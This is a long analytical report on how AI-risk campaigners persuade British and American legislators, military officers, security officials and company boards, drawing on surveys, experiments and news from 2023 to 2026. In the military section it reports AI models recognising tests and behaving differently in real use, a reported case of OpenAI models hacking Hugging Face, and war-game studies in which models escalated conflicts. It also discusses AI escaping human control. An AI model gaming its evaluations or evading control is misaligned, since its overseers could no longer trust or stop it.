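| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters per staff member per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
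| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI did well for a group that started with no contacts in Parliament, but it isn't clearly the fastest or the most efficient. The Big Ask signed up more people per year, although it only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. Zero Hour, which had help from 75,000 registered supporters, may have done as well per staff member. The People's Pledge won the support of 87 MPs in a year, while fewer than 50 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs. ControlAI's 16 months are counted from December 2024, but García Martínez says it was already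 briefing people and asking them to sign that September. Counting from September gives about 75 supporters a year.

lgonza's strongest argument is that the other campaigns raised issues Parliament already knew. Zero Hour, for example, began after MPs had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, whereas few had even heard of superintelligence when ControlAI first wrote to them. On the other hand, the Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, and ControlAI has no law to show yet.

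Most of the people ControlAI briefs are backbenchers, who can ask questions and propose amendments but don't run departments. AI companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI groups in official disclosures for late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, meetings with industry outnumbered those with everyone else by 8.7 to 1, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

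They admit that ministerial meetings and briefings for backbenchers are not directly comparable. Ministers also meet companies as part of their job, and a count of meetings doesn't show what anyone said. But a minister who has met Google many times and a critic of the industry once will probably know Google's arguments better.

### Why "extinction" won signatures

Existential risk came last in the Seismic message test, yet about half of the people ControlAI met signed a statement that mentions extinction. The results aren't directly comparable, because the message test made people choose between extinction and other risks, such as those to jobs and children, while ControlAI asks parliamentarians only whether they will sign. They can agree without thinking extinction is more pressing than unemployment. The campaign also needs far fewer supporters than an election does, since its 125 signatories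 are about 9% of British parliamentarians.

A parliamentarian gets 45 minutes and the chance to ask questions, while people in the message test read a few sentences. Expert opinion did little to persuade people in the AI Impacts surveys, but the list of famous names may also matter more to politicians than to the public. An MP has to defend a signature to journalists and constituents, and can point out that Nobel Prize winners said it first, though nobody has tested this explanation.

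The campaign also doesn't show that the word "extinction" helped. The people who predicted that no one would sign were wrong, but a statement about jobs or national security might have won more signatures. ControlAI could test this by giving different texts to randomly chosen parliamentarians, but it would probably refuse on principle, since García Martínez says the group doesn't want to soften the experts' message.

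A signature proves that a politician is willing to be publicly associated with the claim. García Martínez treats it as evidence that the signatory understands the issue and cares about it, but the signed text supports weaker conclusions. Its first paragraph only reports what other people have said, and that report is true even if those people are wrong. A government MP could sign to remind ministers of a promise, and an opposition MP could sign to embarrass them for not keeping it.

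Signatories may also want different things. For *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords. Berger wants the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat, but also to invest heavily in Britain's own AI so that the country isn't left behind. ControlAI now argues for prohibiting superintelligence, but the statement never mentions a prohibition, so it would be a mistake to count all 125 signatories as supporters of a ban.

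### Private briefings and hearings in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders has sought to inform his colleagues through experts. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that he held a public panel with scientists from both countries in April 2026 and complained of "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. The day after Coxon's resignation, he invited all senators to a private, one-hour briefing on September 16.

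*Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) names three speakers. Hinton was a famous scientist, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had campaigned for years. Ajeya Cotra had helped investigate how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, so she could tell senators about a real incident after studying the evidence herself.

Stan (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. Leaving out the companies avoids a sales pitch, but it also means nobody in the room can answer for them or object. The Senate's 2023 AI forums had a wider mix of speakers. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists speakers including Bengio and the head of the Machine Intelligence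 Research Institute, which warns of extinction, as well as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

Senators can ask basic questions in a private briefing without embarrassment, but the privacy also makes the briefing's effect hard to judge. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports Tegmark's view that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, but he was one of the speakers, so his assessment is not independent.

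Legislation did not follow quickly. On September 10, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that they could do so before the election. The same day, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described the Speaker of the House promising "steady hands" but no legislation. On September 23, Sanders and Greg Casar had unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

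The 2023 forums had also seemed promising. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped host them, said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little the participants disagreed (Fortune, 2023). Nearly three years later, senators were still negotiating. People can easily agree that AI carries risks when nobody is asking them to vote on a particular rule.

Committee hearings are public, and witnesses' statements go on the record, but the majority party calls most of the witnesses. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary, counts four hearings on AI in one week of September 2025. At one of them, three Republican witnesses argued for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. A year later, the journalist Eric Michael Garcia complained of "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens security, privacy and jobs, according to Common Dreams. Both accounts can be right,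 because a hearing on AI may be mainly about who gets to regulate it.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes House Democrats' plans for a select committee on AI if they regained the chamber. They won it in the November midterms and take control in January. The committee could issue subpoenas, orders to testify or hand over documents. An outside expert could then help more by suggesting which company records to ask for than by giving another general warning.

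### Think tanks and funded fellows

Think tanks supply many of the witnesses and some of the staff. One of the three Republican witnesses came from the R Street Institute and another from the Stimson Center. In the survey of 129 state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues, members of both parties on average ranked academics and think tanks second among seven groups to listen to on AI's social and ethical effects. Because the survey grouped academics with think tanks, it can't show whether legislators trust a university more than an institute with corporate donors.

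A fellowship places an expert in a legislator's office, with an outside funder paying the salary. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a group called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the money shifted Congress's attention from present harms to distant catastrophes and promoted rules that would suit leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the foundation.

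The foundation and Horizon replied that the foundation did not choose where fellows went and Horizon did not tell fellows which policies to support. This answers the charge that donors were giving orders, but doesn't fully answer the worry about influence, because a programme can shape policy just by attracting people who already share its funder's concerns.

Both sides can cite the staffer experiment. If legislators trust their own staff more than they trust lobbyists, fellows can convey knowledge that an outsider could not. For the same reason, an office should know who is paying a fellow and what the funder wants. Having fellows with different funders would also help, although a small office may have room for only one.

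### How AI becomes a party issue

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how American legislators are beginning to divide by party over AI. In their survey, 65% of state legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 65% of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans. For police use of AI, the figures were 51% and 18%.

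The researchers then followed real bills and looked for what made each one partisan.

| Law | Focus of the debate | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI that reviews job interviews | Telling applicants and getting consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the same law | Reporting applicants' race to the state | Some Republicans against |
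| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition by police and schools | Several social and ethical harms | Some Republicans in favour |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free from bias. When opponents objected, its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the one that opened the software to public inspection. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, also helped the bill. Jacobson and colleagues argue that industries at risk from AI can win over Republicans who would otherwise oppose regulation.

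No academics testified on Colorado's insurance bill, which had insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The next year, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and so did some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill. The academics may have helped, but the facial recognition bill also restricted government rather than private business, which Republicans may have found easier to accept.

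These few cases all became law, so they can't show how partisanship kills a bill. They are also old. A separate study of roll-call votes found party divisions over consumer protection in state AI bills. One of its researchers says in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* that the study covered 181 bills but was "already dated" because it stopped in 2022. None of the bills Jacobson and colleagues followed was about extinction or superintelligence.

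Campaigners often look for a sponsor from each party, to show both sides that a bill is safe to support. The Illinois amendment suggests this isn't enough. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but some Republicans still voted against it because they disliked what it required. The two sponsors should therefore agree on the problem and the remedy before they introduce a bill. They will probably find it easier to agree on rules for disclosure or testing than on a new agency. In the survey, 45% of legislators supported making companies assess the risks of some AI products, with no significant difference between the parties.

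A sponsor's committee matters as well as their party. The political scientist Christian Fong told Grossmann that when members of Congress join a committee mid-session, the colleagues who usually cosponsor their bills start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. A little-known member of the relevant committee may therefore win a bill more votes than a famous senator who isn't on it.

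In Britain, García Martínez found that a parliamentarian's party made little difference to a briefing. A background in computing, or an interest in problems that need cooperation, such as climate change, mattered more. García Martínez advises against changing the message for different parties, since politicians talk to each other and will notice.

Relying on one party is risky even when that party is in power. lgonza's comparison includes the Conservative Environment Network, which had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. Support from a second party gives some protection, but it usually requires compromise. Moran, the Republican behind the "kill switch" bill, also warns against holding AI back and would be unlikely to sponsor Sanders' ban on superintelligence. A campaigner who wants that ban may have to choose between the stronger bill and a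 sponsor from the second party.

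## Reaching the military and security officials

Armed forces can act on AI risk without waiting for a legislature, because they already have rules for testing equipment, assigning responsibility and controlling the use of force. Officers already know that complicated machines fail and that rivals exploit the failures. A speaker has the harder job of showing them where AI undermines the methods they rely on.

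### Safety concerns in military terms

| What armed forces already manage | The matching AI safety concern | A question an officer could ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | A model gives false answers that look sound | How often is it wrong on our own data, and how would an operator notice? |
| Testing and evaluation | A model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Has anyone tested it in conditions it couldn't tell from real use? |
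| Command responsibility | Nobody can foresee or explain what an AI agent does | Which commander answers for it, and can that person stop it? |
| Escalation | A system acts or advises faster than people can check | What could happen before a person looks? |
| An adversary's advantage | Someone steals the model, tampers with it or misleads it | What could a rival make it do? |

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about a recent incident that involved both reliability and escalation. In spring 2026, according to CNN, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle complains that people worried about rogue AI have mostly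 ignored this case. No AI system escaped anyone's control, but an officer can easily imagine receiving that intelligence report.

A model that behaves well in tests and differently in use is harder to explain, because officers normally trust equipment that has passed its tests. Suppose an AI system that sorts intelligence reports passes 3,000 tests without a serious error. If its true error rate is p, its chance of passing n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. A system that sorts 10,000 reports a day could still make up to about ten serious errors a day at that rate.

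The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in the field as in testing. If it can recognise a test, 3,000 clean results are weak evidence of what it will do in an operation. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

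A speaker could put the concern to an officer like this:

> This system passed every test we gave it, but it can sometimes recognise when it is being tested. We should treat the result like that of an inspection the unit knew was coming. Before we rely on the system, we need a test it can't distinguish from a real operation, a record of what it does in the field, and an officer with the authority and the means to switch it off.

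This version leaves out extinction and superintelligence. It may also make the problem sound easier than it is, because nobody knows how to build a test that a much more capable model could never recognise. But it is a request for something the US Defense Department already does. The department has had an office for testing weapons under realistic conditions since the 1980s, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved its staff in 2025.

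The House Homeland Security Committee raised the same worry about Chinese models in a November report (2026), warning that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". American models can recognise tests too, so a speaker could agree with the committee and ask for equally strict checks on both.

### What officers and cadets trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) tested which features of an AI system make senior officers trust it. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the army was using in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features in each description, such as how precise the technology was and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

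A feature's effect is the average trust in systems that have it minus the average trust in systems that have the baseline alternative. For example, trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person (the baseline), so full autonomy had an effect of −0.09.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
| --- | --- |
| From 0–2 civilian deaths to the highest toll tested | −0.31 |
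| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Which other country also uses the technology | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths mattered far more than any other factor in the table. Officers also trusted AI more when it was under international or US regulation, so a speaker shouldn't assume that a military audience will object to rules. Officers didn't trust AI more when China or Russia was using it too, though Lushenko had expected them to.

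The article's main text doesn't give the number of officers who took part. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but the officers read about technology used during a war. They answered more than three years ago, and none of the descriptions they read mentioned a system that might deceive its testers.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured the behaviour of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries.

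In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of trials, though some may have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting good advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who ignored correct information from their ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

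The cadets' advantage may come from military training or from other differences between the two groups. The public sample answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and got only 52% right in the practice rounds, about the same as guessing. Cadets got 77% right and needed advice less. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

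The most useful result for a speaker is that cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but only 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see the effect of testing as a healthy response to evidence of quality. But the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. If officers respond to test results in the same way, they could place too much trust in a model that behaves well only in tests.

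The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers, but much less inclined to call it "sinister". A speaker will probably do better with them by describing a malfunction and its consequences than by describing an evil machine.

### What security professionals expect

Many people in national security already take loss of control seriously. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports a survey of 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department, according to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

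The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that a third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills 10 million people or more. The median best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2032.

These 111 people are not a random sample of officials, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Still, the results suggest that a speaker can mention loss of control to this audience without losing its attention. The experts described the danger in familiar terms. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they expected basic cybersecurity failures to be the most likely cause of problems such as loss of control and the theft of AI models. The military trade press also covers more extreme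 scenarios. In November, Defense One published Croxton's (2026) *‘I was seriously wrong’*, about experts who think superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year.

### War games and tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials or company heads and respond to a crisis as it unfolds. Officers are used to learning this way, and they have to decide what they would do about a danger instead of only hearing about it.

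Several groups run exercises on advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead countries and AI companies. Races between players tended to be destabilising, and international agreements were common but fragile. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, held about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has long advised the US military, runs crisis exercises in which participants act as the president's national security advisers.

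None of these groups seems to have published a controlled test of whether playing changes people's views. The Intelligence Rising paper relies on what its facilitators noticed. Players may leave more worried, but the designers chose what the AI could do, so a disaster in the game isn't evidence that one is likely. Participants may also have been interested in AI already.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the players. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each run a simulated world of eight countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict,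 and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models in these studies are now old, but a speaker can use the results to explain why an officer should test an AI adviser in a simulated crisis before relying on it in a real one.

### Former officials and retired officers

Serving officers can rarely criticise policy in public, so campaigns look for retired ones. About three quarters of Americans have confidence in the military, and there is experimental evidence that its leaders can influence public opinion. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) reports survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews, in which some participants were told whether senior military leaders supported or opposed a proposed military operation. Hearing that the leaders opposed it reduced public support, and hearing that they supported it raised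 support by less. An earlier report by the same researchers put the decrease at about seven points and the increase at about three.

A general's warning about an AI weapon might therefore influence the public more than a general's endorsement. But those experiments were about sending troops abroad, a subject on which military leaders are obvious experts. No published experiment seems to have tested a retired officer's warning about superintelligence.

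The best-known precedent for former officials speaking out is a January 2007 Wall Street Journal article in which George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn called for a world without nuclear weapons. Shultz and Kissinger were Republican former secretaries of state, Perry was a Democratic former defence secretary, and Nunn was a Democratic former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. All four had spent years managing nuclear deterrence, so they were hard to dismiss as naive. They also listed practical steps, such as giving leaders more warning time before deciding whether to launch.

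President Obama adopted the goal in a speech in Prague in 2009, and the United States and Russia signed a treaty to cut their arsenals the next year. Obama's election and decades of earlier negotiation also contributed to these steps. The US military kept its bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and the Senate still hasn't ratified the nuclear test ban that the four men wanted. Their appeal made the goal respectable among politicians, but there is little sign that it changed how the armed forces planned.

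Some of the same people and their colleagues have since turned to AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison urged the United States and China to begin talks on limiting AI's dangers. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, is vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reports that Browne and Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, support ControlAI's campaign. Browne can help persuade other parliamentarians that the subject is respectable, but his support is not evidence that serving officers agree with him.

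Evidence that retired officers influence serving ones is hard to find. Retired generals know the vocabulary and have had to answer for decisions, which should help, but many work for defence companies, so an audience may ask who is paying them. In the experiment by Camp and colleagues, the disabled veteran who lobbied state legislators had no detectable effect, even on veterans' issues. Cadets responded to how well tested an adviser was, so a retired tester who can explain how a particular evaluation failed may be a better choice for this audience than a more famous general.

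### How the Pentagon answered the September warnings

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed his AI warning at a defence industry conference. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes him describing "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". Michael said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could reduce the potential harms.

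Michael had reasons to distrust Coxon. Anthropic had demanded extra safeguards on military use of its models, and Michael had helped lead the negotiations, which broke down. The department then declared the company a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Michael said the department needed to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Coxon was accusing Anthropic of recklessness, but an official in a legal fight with the company might not have cared about the difference between Coxon and Anthropic.

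Michael doesn't dismiss every AI risk. In June he called the weaponization of AI models concerning (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). In October he threatened AI companies with export controls if they didn't cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). These statements are consistent with the view that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands and that the government should decide who can be trusted with it. A speaker would probably get further with Michael by discussing stolen models than extinction.

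Speakers who ask the department for more testing also have to address its official strategy, which Hegseth signed in January. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* summarises the strategy as saying that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. A good reply is that an unreliable system can also waste time, as happened with the false report about the Chinese ship.

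### Competition with China

Officials listen to arguments about competition with China because these make AI a matter of national defence, which both parties support. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes members of both parties agreeing at a June hearing that the United States must keep its lead. The argument also suits former security officials. Later that month, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified at a House China committee hearing on the theft of American technology (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

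Campaigners who bring up China to get attention for AI safety may end up increasing support for faster weapons development. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults in which 39% supported developing AI weapons. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder, even if no race was under way. Defenders of the race framing answer that China is competing whatever Americans call it, and that a country that slows down alone gives up its influence over how others use the technology. Some conservative men in the Engagious dial tests also worried that China would not restrain itself.

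The two sides disagree partly about which danger is greater. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks racing would cut the chance of China gaining a decisive lead from 30% to 20%, but raise the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 10%. Racing then reduces the expected harm only if a Chinese lead would be more than half as bad as loss of control. An official who has considered only the danger of a Chinese lead will always want to go faster.

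Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, has tried to use the frame to argue for restraint. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) quotes his September letters to the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI: "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology". He asked whether they were building AI that improves itself, whether they could shut down a system that escaped human control, and whether they would accept independent inspections. They had already missed a September 22 deadline to answer his earlier request that they join American companies in slowing down. Khanna said such refusals strengthened the case for a binding treaty between the two governments, though a supporter of racing could cite their silence as proof that China won't cooperate.

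Khanna also asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for two formal assessments. One would cover how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system, and the other how well Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks. This is a shrewd approach to security officials because it asks them to investigate the question themselves instead of accepting a campaigner's answer. Officers and legislators are also more likely to trust an assessment from their own intelligence agencies than a letter from an AI company's critics.

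The second assessment could strengthen either side of the argument. If it found that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, an agreement would look more realistic. As a small precedent, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the assessment found that Chinese leaders pay little attention to the danger, the case for racing would sound stronger, but American officials would still have to plan for an AI system that neither government could stop.

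## Reaching business leaders

Company leaders can often act on an AI risk faster than a legislature or an army because they don't need a vote or a treaty to change how their company builds or uses AI. But they have to justify the cost to the company's owners. The arguments that work depend on whether the company makes advanced AI or buys it.

| | Companies that build advanced AI | Companies that buy AI |
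| --- | --- | --- |
| What leaders stand to lose | Their lead over rivals, the trust of governments, the value of their shares | Money, customers' data, reputation, a lawsuit |
| What they can change | Training, testing, security and release dates | Which model they use, what it may do without approval, the supplier's contract |
| A request they could act on | Let an outside evaluator delay a release | Make the supplier report incidents within a few days |

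### How a risk reaches a board

Most large companies keep a risk register, which lists things that could go wrong and estimates how likely and how costly each one is. A speaker can give the board a decision to make by helping it estimate AI risks and what it would cost to reduce them. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 1% chance each year that an AI agent will make faulty payments that cost it $50 million. The register can show this as an expected loss of $500,000 a year (0.01 × $50 million). If an approval system costs $200,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to $200,000 a year. The system is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by $300,000 a year, which is more than it costs.

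Many companies collect information about risks but don't use it much. *As Threats Intensify, Just 27% of Companies Proactively Use Risk Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the business research group The Conference Board, found that nearly 70% of respondents had dedicated teams or specialists, but only 27% of companies proactively used what they learned to influence decisions.

Directors also have a legal reason to consider AI risks. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor the main risks of the business. After contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people, the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against the company's directors in 2019 because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. These cases are hard to win, but a hospital's lawyer could cite the Blue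 Bell case to argue that the board should receive regular reports on AI agents that handle prescriptions.

Internal auditors check whether a company's safeguards work and usually report to a committee of the board. External auditors mainly check the accounts, so they may ask about AI only where it affects the figures. Directors can also learn about an accident at a competitor directly from the news. After that, they can't easily claim that a similar accident at their own company was unforeseeable.

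### What annual reports reveal

Listed US companies describe their main risks in annual reports. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a similar rise among large European companies. Other counts differ because they cover different companies or years. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a Maastricht University study in which 43% of filers mentioned AI risks in 2024.

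The 83% figure shows that lawyers and executives now think AI belongs on the list of risks, but it is weak evidence of what companies do. *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (The Pomerantz Monitor, 2026) points out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has no specific rules on AI disclosure. Companies therefore have a lot of freedom in what they write, and they have a reason to list risks generously, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company told them about.

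Companies mostly describe the risks AI poses to themselves. In filings up to August 2025, 38% of S&P 500 companies cited damage to their reputation from AI and 20% cited cybersecurity, according to Carrier Management (2025). A company can disclose both risks without considering how its AI systems might harm others.

Few boards have a specialist who could raise that question. The Conference Board found that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed expertise in AI, compared with 27% for cybersecurity. Of 130 executives it surveyed, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, and only 21% planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. A speaker will probably have to explain what an AI agent is before explaining how one could fail.

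### What insurers will cover

Insurers can get a board's attention by charging more, demanding safeguards or refusing to cover a risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The filings don't show how many companies have lost cover.

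AI poses a particular problem for insurers because it can cause many clients to suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $50 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $500 million, and can set its premiums accordingly. But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, one fault could hit them all. If the losses always happened together, the average cost would still be $500 million a year, but the insurer would expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other, which could bankrupt it.

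An AI exclusion in an insurance policy is weak evidence that the insurer expects a disaster. The insurer may just be unable to estimate the risk, or may fear many claims at the same time. A speaker can still use the exclusion to ask a director whether the company's policy would cover a large loss caused by an AI agent.

### What chief executives worry about

The best-known figure on CEOs and catastrophe is more than three years old. In June 2023, 42% of the CEOs polled at a Yale event said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, as Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. According to Futurism, 34% said it could happen in ten years, 8% said five, and 58% were not worried. The CEOs were asked what AI had the potential to do, so one who thought the chance was tiny could still say yes. In the same poll, 42% called the risk overblown.

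No newer survey of CEOs seems to have repeated the question. The ones from 2026 ask about risks to business.

| Survey | Who answered | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conference Board, early 2026 | Fortune 500 CEOs | 60% ranked AI as the leading risk to their industry |
| Conference Board, September–October 2026 | 131 Fortune 500 CEOs | 94% named cybersecurity among their top AI-related concerns |
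| KPMG, published October 2026 | 400 CEOs of large US companies | 85% expected cybercrime and cyber insecurity to affect their prosperity within three years |

The 60% figure is easy to misuse, because many of those CEOs may have been worried about having too little AI. CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes the risk as investing too little in AI and falling behind rivals, or investing too much and earning little from it.

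Peck (2026) reports in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* that concern about AI rose significantly between the summer and autumn surveys. The autumn survey began about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but the published result doesn't show whether CEOs were thinking of his warning, the summer's hacking incidents or something else. CEOs' answers suggest that cybersecurity is the easiest topic for starting a conversation with them about AI risk. In the KPMG survey, 73% of CEOs gave data and privacy risks from AI agents as a reason for spending more on cybersecurity, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*.

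A speaker should consider that the board may want to adopt AI faster than the chief executive does. In TechIntelPro's *BCG Survey Reveals AI Implementation Gap Between CEOs and Boards* (2026), 61% of CEOs said their boards were pushing for a faster AI transformation than was prudent. Directors might describe the disagreement differently, but some CEOs would probably welcome an outsider urging the board to be careful.

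### Why the sum fails for a catastrophe

The calculation for the bank works because the bank pays for its own mistake. In a catastrophe, most of the cost falls on other people, and a company can't lose more than it is worth:

expected loss to the company = yearly chance × (damage or company's value, whichever is smaller)

Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage worldwide. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would halve that chance. These figures are invented.

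| | For the company | For everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if it happens | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
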